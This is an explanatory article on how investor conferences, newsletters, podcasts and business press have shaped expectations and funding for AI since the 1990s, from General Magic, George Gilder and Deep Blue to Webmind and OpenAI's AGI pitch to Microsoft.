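# How investor conferences and business media have shaped expectations about AI since the 1990s

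## How do claims about AI travel between labs, reporters and investors?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to build machines able to do what people do by thinking, such as reading, planning or recognising a face. These machines are expensive, and much of the money is spent before anyone knows how well they will work, so the people who build them have to talk to funders about the future. Since the 1990s, much of this talk has been public. It takes place at investor conferences, where company leaders and forecasters address people who decide where money goes, and in investor newsletters, the business press and listed companies' earnings calls. Sociologists use "expectation" to mean a shared belief about what a technology will do that people act on before anyone knows whether it is true. Hype is a narrower term for claims that go beyond the evidence and attract attention or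 money because they do.

### One claim, from a stage to a funding round

In May 2019 Sam Altman, the new chief executive of OpenAI, gave an interview at an event run by StrictlyVC, a media company that covers venture capital (investment in young private companies in return for part ownership). StrictlyVC's founder, Connie Loizos, asked how OpenAI would earn money. Altman answered that it had never had any revenue and had no idea how it might get some. He said investors had only a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system how to earn them a return. People laughed, and Altman told them that he meant it. Such a system is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning one able to do the full range of human mental work, though definitions differ. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024) treats the exchange as the key to OpenAI's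 early finances, because the company offered investors a machine that did not exist in place of a business plan.

Loizos, who had asked the question on stage, also wrote the news story about the answer. It appeared within days on the technology news site TechCrunch, under the headline "Sam Altman's Leap of Faith". In a passage that Mind Matters (2021) reprinted, she noted that OpenAI expected to spend billions on computing and staff, and guessed that it would find the money, if only because of Altman's charm.

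On 22 July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. OpenAI (2019) announced that the two companies would develop a computing platform "which will scale to AGI", and Microsoft (2019) said the partnership's purpose was to "deliver on the promise of artificial general intelligence". About ten weeks later, Altman said at TechCrunch's Disrupt conference that OpenAI would need far more money. Vanian (2019) called Microsoft's billion "petty cash" by comparison in *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*.

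The order of events does not prove that the interview led Microsoft to invest. According to Kahn's *The inside story of ChatGPT* (2023), Microsoft had worked with OpenAI since 2016 and had its own reasons for the deal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wanted to show that the company could keep up in AI, had failed to hire a famous AI scientist, and was already building the kind of computer that OpenAI needed. The two companies were probably talking before May. The promise of AGI clearly shaped how both described the deal, but it is much harder to tell how far it persuaded Microsoft to sign.

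### Who speaks, and what a bold claim earns them

A higher valuation lets founders raise capital more cheaply and makes their staff richer. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's founders, executives and employees were selling shares to outside investors at a reported valuation of $29 billion. Kahn found that investors wanted to buy far more shares than were on offer.

Researchers' salaries and grants can grow with the promise of their field. OpenAI paid its first lead scientist, Ilya Sutskever, $1.9 million a year in its early years, when it was still a nonprofit. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) places much of the responsibility for AI hype with researchers, and defines hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. By that definition, Altman's answer in 2019 was hype whether or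 not it later came true. Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and expertise in artificial intelligence*, draws on interviews with 25 AI specialists in Britain and concludes that hype strongly influences research cultures, which in turn help to produce it.

Venture capitalists earn most of their profit from a few companies that grow enormously, which pay for the many that fail, so a modest forecast is of little use to them. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) adds that vague promises attract a wider range of investors than precise ones, and that a promise about the distant future can hold attention for years because nobody can check it. The paper is theoretical and relies on statements by AGI's promoters, so it explains why such claims might suit investors but doesn't measure whether investors respond to them. Its argument also fits predictions of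 when superhuman machines will arrive better than forecasts of next year's revenue, which can soon be checked.

Banks and research firms pay analysts to assess companies or markets. Bank analysts have a known conflict of interest because their employers may also earn fees from the companies they assess. Independent firms such as Morningstar sell their research to investors, while industry analysts such as Gartner sell forecasts to companies that buy technology. Analysts can see value in publicity even when it brings in little revenue at first. Dan Romanoff of Morningstar told Kahn that the OpenAI partnership was good marketing for Microsoft even if it did not immediately add much to its cloud revenue.

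Reporters seldom gain directly when a share price rises, but their employers earn money from subscriptions, advertising and events, and a striking forecast helps with all of these. A reporter who wants another interview also has some reason to go easy on the person being interviewed. But the business press also publishes information that founders would rather keep private. For example, Kahn obtained documents in which OpenAI projected a loss of $544.5 million for 2022 on revenue of under $30 million.

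### The channels

Conferences make money from tickets and sponsors, so they need speakers whom people will pay to hear. When Altman returned to StrictlyVC in San Francisco in January 2023, the room was full to standing, and a speaker on an earlier panel told the audience that she knew whom they were waiting for. Altman did a fair amount to calm them, calling systems like ChatGPT "impressive but not robust". The same evening he said that the good case for AI was so good that "you sound like a crazy person talking about it", and that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". Kahn's article reported all of this, but its pull quotes were the "crazy person" and "lights-out" remarks.

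In September 2026, President Trump phoned Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, while Huang was onstage at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles, and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang agreed, and Stanciuc (2026) made the call the headline of a report, *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit*. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI companies depend on, and gains if the public is calm about AI. The investor Michael Burry argues that warnings of disaster may also help AI companies as they prepare to sell shares to the public (IBTimes UK, *Michael Burry Blasts OpenAI and Anthropic Chiefs Over Doomsday Talk*, 2026).

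Newsletters rely on subscribers who pay for the writer's judgement, and this can conflict with pursuing famous guests. Stratechery made *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* free to read, on the ground that Altman "should not be the reason to subscribe". Podcasts often do not separate interviewers from investors. Brad Gerstner, who questioned Altman on the BG2 podcast in autumn 2025, also runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital. Yet he raised the sceptics' question of how a company with a reported $13 billion of annual revenue could commit to spending $1.4 trillion. Altman replied that revenue was "well more" than $13 billion, Fortune (2025) reported.

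In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a live talk show about technology and business that had started in October 2024 and streamed for three hours each weekday. OpenAI (2026) promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions, but placed it in the company's strategy department and said that it wanted the team's help with communications and marketing. The show would also wind down its advertising business, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in Major Move Into Media*. It would then depend financially on a company that it covers. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) quotes Altman as expecting the hosts to go no easier on OpenAI than before.

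On an earnings call, a listed company's leaders present quarterly results and answer analysts' questions. They often hold shares in the company, so a confident forecast can make them richer the same afternoon. A company files a prospectus with the US market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), before its initial public offering (IPO), when it first sells shares to the public. The company uses the prospectus to sell the shares but must also list the risks of buying them, and false statements in it can lead to costly legal penalties.

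### The sociology of expectations

A small research field that took shape around 2000 studies how statements about the future affect the present. Scholars of innovation, economics and sociology formed the Expectations Network in 2002. Its *About the network* gives their starting observation: new fields often rely heavily on visionary claims, and as they mature the early hype often turns out to be far out of proportion to the results. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) proposed to look *at* the future instead of *into* it, which means asking who made a forecast, who believed it and what they did next, rather than guessing whether it will come true. This matters most before a product reaches the market, when investment has to continue although nobody can yet show that the product is useful.

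*The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, by Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente (2006), gave the field the name most later readers know. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, summarises its central idea: promising a technology brings in the investment, talent and legitimacy that make the promise more likely to come true. Barkett applies this to two essays from autumn 2024, one by Altman and one by Dario Amodei, the head of the rival lab Anthropic. Both writers make prophecies while denying that they are prophets, and both make their own kind of company look necessary to a good future without presenting it as a business. Barkett acknowledges that a close reading of the two texts cannot show whether readers believed them. Much of the field has a similar limit, as its case histories trace how a promise spreads much better than they show how much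 money it moved.

Van Lente's doctoral thesis, *Promising technology* (1993), argues that people turn promises into requirements. Later writers call this the promise-requirement cycle. It begins when someone points to an opportunity, as OpenAI did with AGI. Others accept the promise and provide resources, as Microsoft did with $1 billion. The resources come with terms that turn the hope into a task. OpenAI had to develop new supercomputing technology with Microsoft and use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. By 2023, after Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $10 billion more, the terms were financial as well. According to Kahn's documents, once the first investors had recovered their capital, Microsoft would take 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had earned back $13 billion, and then 49% until it had made a profit of $92 billion. OpenAI had no idea in 2019 how it would earn revenue,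 but now it had to earn a great deal. Its forecast of $1 billion in revenue for 2024 began a new round of the cycle.

Competition strengthens the pressure to act on a technology's promise. Van Lente's example was the worldwide race to develop high-definition television. In a race, staying out is risky even for those who doubt the technology's value. Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" after ChatGPT appeared.

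### Three effects that a claim can have

Investors can learn from some claims about AI. In 2023, for example, Altman told them that ChatGPT looked worse on the hundredth use than on the first, and knowing this could save them money.

Other claims coordinate people who would otherwise wait for each other. *The consequences of our expectations* (Carrigan, 2019) lists this first among the effects that the sociologist Jens Beckert attributes to expectations, and Joly and Le Renard (2021) likewise see promises as a way to align the expectations of many actors. Suppose, for example, that a chipmaker, a cloud company and a lab could together build a machine that would earn each of them $2 billion, but that a company that commits loses $1 billion unless the other two also commit. Each should commit only if the probability *p* that both of the others will do so satisfies 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3.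 If all three put *p* at a quarter, none commits and the machine isn't built. A confident forecast on stage might raise *p* to a half without providing any new information about the machine, partly because everyone in the room knows that the others heard it too.

Brown, writing about biotechnology, stresses that hype harms the people it misleads with exaggerated futures. *Promises and Myths of Artificial Intelligence* (Hirsch-Kreinsen and Krokowski, 2024) argues that the vagueness of the term "AI" makes it easier to mislead people. Highly specialised systems gain prestige from being associated with general intelligence, and predictions of social benefit often rest on surveys of experts that nobody then tests.

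One sentence can have all of these effects on different listeners, and whether it later proves accurate does not show which effect it had. A forecast that was unsupported at the time may come true because enough people acted on it.

### When the promises fail

An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it collapse after disappointed promises. Such promises date from the start of the field, whose pioneers Technology's Stories calls "consummate promise makers". Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* quotes the linguist John Hutchins, who called the years from 1954 to 1966 "the decade of optimism" in machine translation. A critical report shocked British researchers in 1973. HIIG's *AI in the hype cycle* (2019) describes the wider pattern of exaggerated expectations, disappointment and withdrawn funds. The winter that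 matters most for the 1990s followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules supplied by human specialists. Companies sold them in the 1980s, often on costly special-purpose computers. The rules proved hard to maintain, cheaper ordinary machines caught up around 1987, and customers and government funders pulled back. By about 1990, buyers associated the words "artificial intelligence" with money that they or their competitors had lost, so many companies dropped the label and sold similar techniques as "knowledge-based systems" or simply as software. Galanos argues that in such periods hype moves from one social group to another, sometimes under a new name, rather than fading.

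### A loop, as a hypothesis

Together, these pieces suggest a loop in which a forecast brings in money, computing power or staff, these produce a result, and the result supports a larger forecast. OpenAI's figures seem to fit this pattern, with $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, up to $10 billion more in 2023, and $1.4 trillion of spending commitments by late 2025. But they would look much the same if investors had ignored the forecasts and paid for a technology that kept improving.

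Each link needs its own evidence. Money may follow a forecast that did nothing to attract it, as the Microsoft case shows. A result can also come without a forecast. ChatGPT's release set off a rush among venture capitalists to buy OpenAI shares, although OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had not known whether it would work as a public product and Altman had expected about a tenth of the attention it received. A new forecast can also come before a result. At Disrupt in 2019, ten weeks after Microsoft's money and three years before ChatGPT, Altman was already describing the need for far more capital.

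A Quartz commentary on Altman's talk of superintelligence (AI cleverer than all humans) argued that a loss-making company with a $500 billion valuation is "locked into promising the world", because investors will not pay such sums for small improvements to a chatbot. If so, forecasts should grow with valuations even in years when the technology has improved little.

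## What were investors told about machine intelligence in the 1990s?

After customers lost money on expert systems, founders seeking funding for clever software usually did better if they didn't call it AI. Investors in the 1990s therefore heard about agents, neural networks, personalisation and speech recognition, and IBM denied that its chess computer used AI. Galanos criticises the idea of AI winters partly because AI is a bundle of applications, and engineers kept improving many of them while funders distrusted the name. Few founders openly asked for money to build a thinking machine. One who did, Ben Goertzel of Webmind, wrote a detailed account of how he raised the money and how it ran out.

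### Agents that would run errands

In the software industry, an agent was a program that acted for its user without step-by-step instructions. General Magic, a California company started by three former Apple employees in 1990, made the biggest promises about agents. It sold Magic Cap, an operating system for handheld devices, and Telescript, a programming language. General Magic told developers that programs written in Telescript would travel across a network, search for information, monitor it and deal with other agents on the user's behalf. Its partners were some of the largest electronics and telephone companies. Several invested up to $6 million each, and AT&T opened PersonaLink, a network for the agents, in September 1994.

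In December 1994 General Magic filed to sell four million shares at $13, which would have raised $52 million. Pen-Based Computing, a trade journal, told its readers about "intelligent, mobile software agents". Nine weeks later the company sold 5.5 million shares at $14 (General Magic, 1995), which increased the offering by almost half, to $77 million before fees. Other accounts put the total at $96 million. The company's announcement described it as a developer of "object-oriented software platform technologies", a phrase that hardly suggests machine intelligence.

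General Magic warned investors that it expected no profit until at least 1997 and would probably need more capital. MicroDesign Resources' *General Magic Reveals RISC Strategy* (1995) reported this alongside the founders' holdings of 1.6 to 2.1 million shares each, worth over $20 million per founder at the offering price. The founders would do well even if the company failed, provided the share price held long enough for them to sell.

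Telescript agents could visit only computers that ran Telescript, so they were useful only if many other companies adopted the language, while anyone with a browser could already use the web. AT&T closed PersonaLink in 1996. That year Marc Porat, General Magic's chief executive, revised the company's pitch at the Demo '96 conference, arguing that the web was passive and that General Magic would turn it into something to which people could "delegate agents" (General Magic, 1996). The industry press had taken the idea seriously. Stewart Alsop, InfoWorld's editor-in-chief, expected General Magic to be the first company to compete with Sun Microsystems in this kind of software, according to Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet. General Magic closed in 2002.

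Smaller companies made agents that ran on ordinary websites. Firefly, which grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended music by finding users with similar tastes, and Microsoft bought it in 1998. Shopping bots compared prices across online stores. Some stores blocked them, since a shop gains little from a visitor who looks only at the price. Even so, Amazon bought Junglee, which made such software, for about $180 million in its own shares in 1998. Founders often did well by selling to a larger company before it was clear whether their agent could make a profit by itself.

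### Fraud detection, recommendations and speech

HNC Software of San Diego made a narrower promise, to detect credit-card fraud, and kept it. Its main product, Falcon, used a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights. Falcon compared each card payment with the cardholder's earlier spending and scored how likely it was to be fraudulent. Banks could check within months whether it reduced their losses. HNC went public in 1995, and Falcon eventually screened a large proportion of American card payments. The credit-scoring company Fair Isaac bought HNC in 2002, during the slump in technology shares.

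Net Perceptions, a Minnesota company, sold the kind of recommendation engine that suggests a book because similar customers bought it. Amazon was an early customer. The company went public in April 1999, when almost any internet business could. *IPOs doubling on the first day*, a list hosted by the University of Florida, shows 117 IPOs that doubled on their first day that year, against 39 in the previous 24 years combined. Recommendation engines have since become standard in online shops, but within five years of the IPO, Net Perceptions' directors were proposing to liquidate it. Many of its customers were dot-com companies that failed, and others wrote their own software.

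The largest of these companies by market value was Lernout & Hauspie, a Belgian maker of speech recognition software. Its founders, Jo Lernout and Pol Hauspie, told investors that people would soon talk to computers instead of typing. The company listed on Nasdaq in 1995, Microsoft invested $45 million in 1997, and by early 2000 its market value was nearly $10 billion. Much of its reported growth came from South Korea, where quarterly sales had supposedly risen from under $100,000 to almost $59 million in a year. In August 2000 the Wall Street Journal reported that some of the Korean customers it had contacted said they had bought little or nothing. The company filed for bankruptcy protection in November, and a Belgian court convicted both founders of fraud in 2010.

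The technology worked, although Lernout & Hauspie had reported sales that were not real. Months before its collapse, the company used its shares to buy Dragon Systems, whose program could take dictation at normal speaking speed. Dragon's founders, James and Janet Baker, had worked on the problem for some twenty years and ended up with almost nothing. Their software went to another company and stayed on sale for years.

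### Two kinds of newsletter

Most investors could not judge a speech recogniser or an optical switch for themselves, so some paid a writer to do it. Esther Dyson's newsletter, Release 1.0, cost several hundred dollars a year and went to a small circle of executives, founders and venture capitalists. An issue typically covered one emerging kind of software and the companies working on it, but did not advise readers when to buy or sell. Many of the same people met each spring at her conference, PC Forum, where founders could talk with investors and possible customers in the corridors. Dyson also put her own money into young companies. Her influence came through private conversations and early funding rounds, so it cannot be measured from daily share prices.

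George Gilder, a former speechwriter for Republican politicians, wrote for a larger audience that could act on his advice the same morning. He wrote about bandwidth, the capacity of networks to carry data, and predicted that internet traffic would grow so fast that the makers of fibre-optic and wireless equipment would become the great companies of the age. His eight-page monthly newsletter, the Gilder Technology Report, explained these technologies and listed the companies he expected to win. It cost $295 a year, according to Futrelle (2002) in *What happened to tech's biggest fan?*.

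Gilder said he was no stock picker and only tried to make sense of rising technologies. His website told visitors it was "not too late to grow very rich on technology" and quoted a satisfied subscriber who said one trade would pay for the subscription many times over. A later sales letter, Gilder Technology Report's *What's the Key to Investing in the Right Stocks*, offered six share tips and showed $100,000 turning into $223,500 in a year. Futrelle reasonably doubted that many people would pay $295 out of idle curiosity.

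*The New Prophet of a Techno Faith Rich in Profits* (Rothstein, 2000), a New York Times article by one of the newsletter's readers, reports that Gilder's newsletter had some 65,000 readers in September 2000. If all of them paid full price, it took in about $19 million a year. *The Revolution Is Coming, Eventually* (Hafner, 2003) gives a higher figure of 110,000 subscribers in early 2000, but this includes Gilder's other newsletters. By then he had 55 staff and half a dozen annual conferences, of which Telecosm was the best known, and the banks Merrill Lynch and Hambrecht were competing to float his company at $150 million to $200 million.

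### What a mention by Gilder was worth

The Wall Street Journal once wrote that Gilder's "slightest utterance can move markets", a line that WBUR's *The Gilder Boom* (2003) used to introduce him to radio listeners. His 65,000 subscribers received the same company's name on the same day, and many of the companies were small. If one subscriber in a hundred had bought $5,000 of a company's shares, their orders would have totaled $3.25 million, enough to push up the price of a rarely traded share. Readers who knew this had a reason to buy even if they doubted Gilder's analysis, because they expected other readers to buy.

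Xcelera.com, for example, was called Scandinavia until late 1999 and owned a 331-room hotel in the Canary Islands. It bought a majority stake in an internet networking company, changed its name, received an investment from Hewlett-Packard and sold the hotel in January 2000. Gilder recommended its shares in mid-February. Kenner and Niederhoffer (2000) noted in *The X-Files*, a column for the financial site TheStreet.com, that the shares had doubled in the three days since he recommended them. Xcelera had reported $11 million of revenue the year before, and the market now valued it at over $7 billion.

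But the price had already been rising fast. Adjusted for share splits, it went from 67 cents to $284 in a year. That is nearly nine doublings, and only the last came after Gilder's recommendation. A share rising that fast might have doubled again without him, but it doubled within three days of publication, so his recommendation probably had some effect.

The case of Sorrento Networks, a maker of optical switches, is weaker. Its shares rose more than 12% on 23 January 2001, five days after a short mention in the newsletter. Light Reading's *Sorrento Rides a Gilded Wave* (2001) connected the two, but also noted that the whole market was recovering, and Sorrento had just announced patents, a new finance chief, a revenue forecast and a merger vote. Its shares had traded between $10 and $145 within twelve months, so a 12% rise in a day was not unusual. Gilder's item, headed "Stealthy Sorrento",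 told investors almost nothing new. It mostly remarked that nobody outside the company could tell how the switch worked. If the mention did move the price, readers were responding more to Gilder's attention than to information about the product.

These examples are also a biased sample, because columnists have little reason to write about a recommendation after which nothing happened. The Gilder stories are much weaker evidence than the studies of press coverage of internet companies, in which finance researchers compared many events with the movement of the market.

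Whether subscribers made money depended mostly on when they joined. *The 76% Solution* (2006), an article by an admirer on Daily Speculations, reports that Gilder's listed companies gained 344% between the market's low in October 2002 and March 2006, compared with 107% for Nasdaq. But Gilder's audience was largest in 2000, when Nasdaq fell about 39%, so many of his readers probably bought near the top.

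In his book *Telecosm*, published in September 2000, Gilder named nine "stars". By April 2002 Qualcomm, the best performer, had lost 34%. Texas Instruments had lost 49%, Broadcom 85% and Lucent 88%. The other five had each lost at least 95%, including Global Crossing, which was down 99%. Someone who put $1,000 into each when the book came out would have had about $1,620 left of the original $9,000. Futrelle adds that Qualcomm was still up more than 800% since Gilder first praised it in 1996.

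The crash also ruined Gilder. Hafner found that by 2003 he had 8,500 subscribers and five employees, and that a former business partner held a claim on his house. Om.co's *George Gilder, deconstructed* explains that while subscriptions were growing, new ones had offset the taxable income from old ones, so his tax bill soared when readers left in large numbers. Gilder blamed the collapse largely on deflation and the regulation of telephone companies. He kept his faith in the technology, and 350 loyal followers attended his conference in August 2003. He was partly right about the technology, since Internet traffic eventually filled much of the fibre, but by then many of the shareholders who had paid for it had lost their money.

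### Deep Blue and IBM's share price

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a six-game match in New York. Computers had been getting better at chess for decades, and specialists expected a machine to win eventually. IBM turned the match into a world event. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an eyewitness account, reports that the press room had space for 90 people but more than 300 journalists received accreditation, so IBM moved them to half of the building's top floor. Most reporters presented the match as man against machine, with Kasparov defending the honour of the species.

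IBM's web pages for the matches said that Deep Blue did not use artificial intelligence, but Korf, a computer scientist in Los Angeles, disputed this in print. The machine searched an enormous number of possible positions, a technique that AI researchers had studied since the 1950s. IBM sold large computers to customers who used them for practical calculations, and it may have seen little benefit in a term that still reminded them of failed expert systems. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a later page on the company's history, instead presents the victory as pointing to a future in which supercomputers and AI could simulate human thinking.

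Many retellings add that the match made IBM's shareholders richer, and EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* states that favourable publicity raised the share price and added billions to the company's value. IBM was worth somewhat more than $80 billion at the time, so a 3% rise would have added about $2.5 billion, and a share like IBM's can easily move that much in a week without news. The American market also rose by almost 6% that May. A company of IBM's size that rose as much as the market would have gained nearly $5 billion. IBM split its shares that month and spent about $7 billion on buybacks over the year, and investors tend to welcome both.

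To show an effect, one would have to subtract the market's return from IBM's on the first trading day after each game and find a difference larger than the share's normal daily swings. The popular claim comes with no such calculation. It may still contain some truth, since EBSCO also reports that sales of supercomputers boomed, and higher expected sales would justify a higher share price. But the figure of "billions" is not evidence for it. IBM certainly got a great deal of free coverage, and it retired the machine soon afterwards, when another match could only have damaged the story.

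### Webmind and the thinking machine

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had taught in Australia and New Zealand, set out to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program, a goal most of the industry avoided mentioning. He hoped the program would grow into a "global brain" spread over the internet. In early 1998, the family of a co-founder, Lisa Pazer, gave his company its first money, which was enough for a few months. The company was first called Intelligenesis and later Webmind. *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001), written a week after the company closed, describes how he and his partners planned to make money while the program was unfinished. They would use pieces of it to predict financial markets from the news.

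The language was softer for business customers. In *WebMind*, Goertzel presented "business intelligence" software that evolved its own "digital intuition" and used it to answer questions. The same code could thus be described as a mind, an intuition or a market forecasting tool, depending on the audience.

Venture capitalists turned the founders down at first. Then Tom Petzinger, a columnist at the Wall Street Journal, wrote about them on the front of the paper's second section, and wealthy readers sent enough money to keep the company going for about half a year. After that, a friend lent them money and a small investment firm in Chicago invested. One of the firm's partners would tell other investors that the company was the best "cocktail party investment" they would ever see. If the machine worked, they would be incredibly rich, and if it failed, they could at least say they had been in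 on "a really interesting swindle". Goertzel thought that only a handful of his backers understood what he was trying to do. The others, he wrote, saw smart people doing something that looked exciting in the middle of a bubble.

In 1999 the founders were persuading venture capitalists to invest less than they wanted to. Andy Siciliano, who had run currency trading at the bank UBS, became chief executive and brought in his own money and his friends'. The staff grew to 130, with 60 in Brazil. The promise-requirement cycle was unusual here because investors set few requirements for the thinking machine itself. But they needed to see revenue, so the staff kept interrupting their work on the machine to build simpler products. Hardly anyone would buy the market predictor, because there were so many frauds in that business that customers didn't believe a real one. A program for sorting documents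 found a few buyers, but many were dot-com companies that soon had no money to spend.

The research looked finished several times. Goertzel recalls believing in 1999 that real intelligence was very close, shortly before the team decided to rewrite the core of the system. Version 0.5 of the AI engine ran in early 2001 with over 750,000 lines of code. It was hundreds of times too slow to teach, and its hundreds of interacting settings were hard to tune. In *Webmind*, an essay from the month the company closed, Goertzel called real AI "still basically the stuff of science fiction", but said his company had produced a detailed design for it and much of the code. He was unemployed and looking for new backers then, so his estimate that the machine was three-quarters complete deserves some suspicion, although he was also frank about his own mistakes.

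A shortage of cash finally forced Webmind to close on 2 April 2001. An overseas media group that had agreed to invest in the summer of 2000 withdrew after eight months of negotiation. A replacement round collapsed when a minor scandal about one of the investors appeared in the news. Goertzel noticed that news coverage had now ended the company, after a newspaper article had saved it in 1998. He does not say how much money it spent in total.

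Some of the staff kept working on the engine without pay. Around 2002 Goertzel was editing a book about machines with broad, human-level abilities, and he asked friends for a title because "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, a researcher who had worked for him at Webmind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel writes that he did not much like the term but found nothing better, and that he learned years later that Mark Gubrud had used it in a 1997 article. The book came out in 2005. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, which Google bought, and in 2019 Altman and Microsoft used the term to describe the purpose of a billion-dollar investment.

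## How did conferences connect forecasters of machine intelligence with money?

Webmind found its early investors through a newspaper column. In 1998, a conversation in a hotel bar at Gilder's conference for investors led to an essay that became one of the most widely discussed warnings about intelligent machines of its day. In 2010, Shane Legg, who had worked at Webmind, and his partners found money for another thinking machine through a conference in San Francisco. Participants have described both meetings, and none mentions an investment that came out of the 1998 conversation. The 2010 meeting led to an investment of £1.4 million, which began a chain of events that led to Google's purchase of Legg's company and, less certainly, to the founding of OpenAI.

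### Lake Tahoe, autumn 1998

People went to Gilder's Telecosm conference mainly to hear which makers of network equipment would do well, but that year's programme included a debate on whether machines could be conscious. Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a reading machine for the blind, spoke about his forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and then joined a panel with John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley. *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (Mind Matters, 2021), in which the panel's moderator recalls the event, summarises Kurzweil as forecasting that people would upload themselves into computers within thirty years.

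In *The 21st Century* (Kurzweil, 2001), the text of a talk he gave in November 2000, Kurzweil bases his argument on a graph of 49 computers, starting with the machines that processed the 1890 American census. Computing power had doubled every three years early in the 20th century, every two years in the middle and about every year by the end. Engineers had gone from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and chips, and whenever one technology stopped improving, another was ready. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, described only chips, the fifth of these technologies. Kurzweil expected it to fail within 10 to 18 years and computing with molecules to take over.

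He then estimated how much computing a human brain does. He multiplied about 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 20 million billion calculations per second. He expected machines to reach this raw capacity by around 2020. By 2050, he said, $1,000 of computing would equal the capacity of all the human brains on Earth.

Kurzweil thought most people missed this because they expected progress to continue at a constant pace. He told his audience that if the pace doubled every decade, the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. The figure comes from counting ten years at twice the 2000 pace, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, which makes 20,460. This is somewhat too high because it counts each decade at the speed reached only at its end. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800, which hardly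 changes the conclusion.

The graph does not show why the growth happened. Kurzweil quoted Randy Isaac of IBM, who thought Moore's law had become a set of industry expectations, because every chipmaker knew what it had to achieve in two or four years to stay competitive and worked to achieve it. If so, the trend was an expectation in the sociologists' sense, and it might end when companies stopped believing in it or paying for it. Kurzweil answered that the growth was much older than the chip industry. That is a fair point, but his forecast still assumed that a pattern from the past hundred years would continue for another fifty. Computing capacity is also useless without the right program. Kurzweil expected researchers to find one by scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying its methods, although a detailed picture of a brain would not necessarily show how it works.

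Searle's objection applied to computers of any speed. *Letter re. John Searle's review of Ray Kurzweil, April 8, 1999* (Moravec, 1999) summarises Searle's "Chinese Room" argument, in which a person blindly follows rules that produce an intelligent conversation but does not understand the conversation. Searle thought a computer was in the same position, because its symbols mean something only to the people who use it. He made the objection again in April 1999 in "I Married a Computer", a review for The New York Review of Books, where he also observed that Kurzweil had invented some of the laws his forecasts relied on.

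Kurzweil complained in a letter to The New York Review of Books that Searle had attacked a caricature. His main answer, which Angelica (2001) sent to an internet mailing list, was that by Searle's reasoning people would not understand anything either, since a brain cell passing on a chemical signal knows nothing. The two sides disagreed about whether to look for understanding in the person following the rules or in the whole system of person and rules. An investor could ignore the question, since a program that answered customers as if it understood them would sell equally well whether or not it did. The question mattered much more for Kurzweil's promise that people could live on as software, because a copy without an inner life would be of little use to the original person.

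### Bill Joy's essay

Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, also spoke at the conference but missed Kurzweil's talk and the panel. He was sitting with Searle in the hotel bar when Kurzweil came over and the two resumed their argument. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) says that he had heard such talk before and considered it science fiction, but now someone he respected was presenting intelligent robots as a near-term possibility. Kurzweil gave him part of the unpublished book. Joy was particularly disturbed by a passage about people becoming so dependent on machines that turning them off would amount to suicide. He learned only when he turned the page that it was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people.

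Joy showed the passage to friends and flew to Los Angeles to discuss it over dinner with Danny Hillis, who had built supercomputers. Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. Joy was not reassured. His essay appeared in Wired in April 2000.

Joy argued that robots, engineered organisms and molecule-sized machines could all copy themselves, so the damage from an accident or an attack might keep growing, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and government laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies for profit, and a small group might soon need only knowledge to misuse them. He thought defences would be dangerous too. He therefore proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people would not develop the most dangerous technologies and would limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He pointed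 out that the United States had given up biological weapons unilaterally and that an international convention followed in 1972. He wanted similar inspections, backed by a code of conduct for scientists, and conceded that inspectors would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

Kurzweil called Joy's proposal unfeasible and "basically totalitarian". He said nanotechnology was not a single field that a government could close, but the result of thousands of projects that each made something a little smaller. He agreed with Joy about the dangers, though, and often ended up defending Joy's forecasts when they shared a panel with sceptics.

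Gilder and his colleague Richard Vigilante replied with "Stop Everything... It's Techno-Horror!" in The American Spectator, a conservative magazine that Gilder had recently bought. They objected mainly that controlling research on the scale Joy wanted would require a very powerful state, and they thought he had given a new argument to people who had always wanted such a state to control markets. Gilder had a commercial reason to dislike the essay, because his conferences and newsletter depended on enthusiasm for new technology. But his point about state power is serious, and Joy had partly conceded it when he wrote about inspections.

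Kurzweil and Joy remember the same people being in the bar. In a discussion printed in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil says that Joy's essay came out about eight months later, but it came out about a year and a half later. He also says that people had written some ten thousand articles about it, a figure best read as "a great many".

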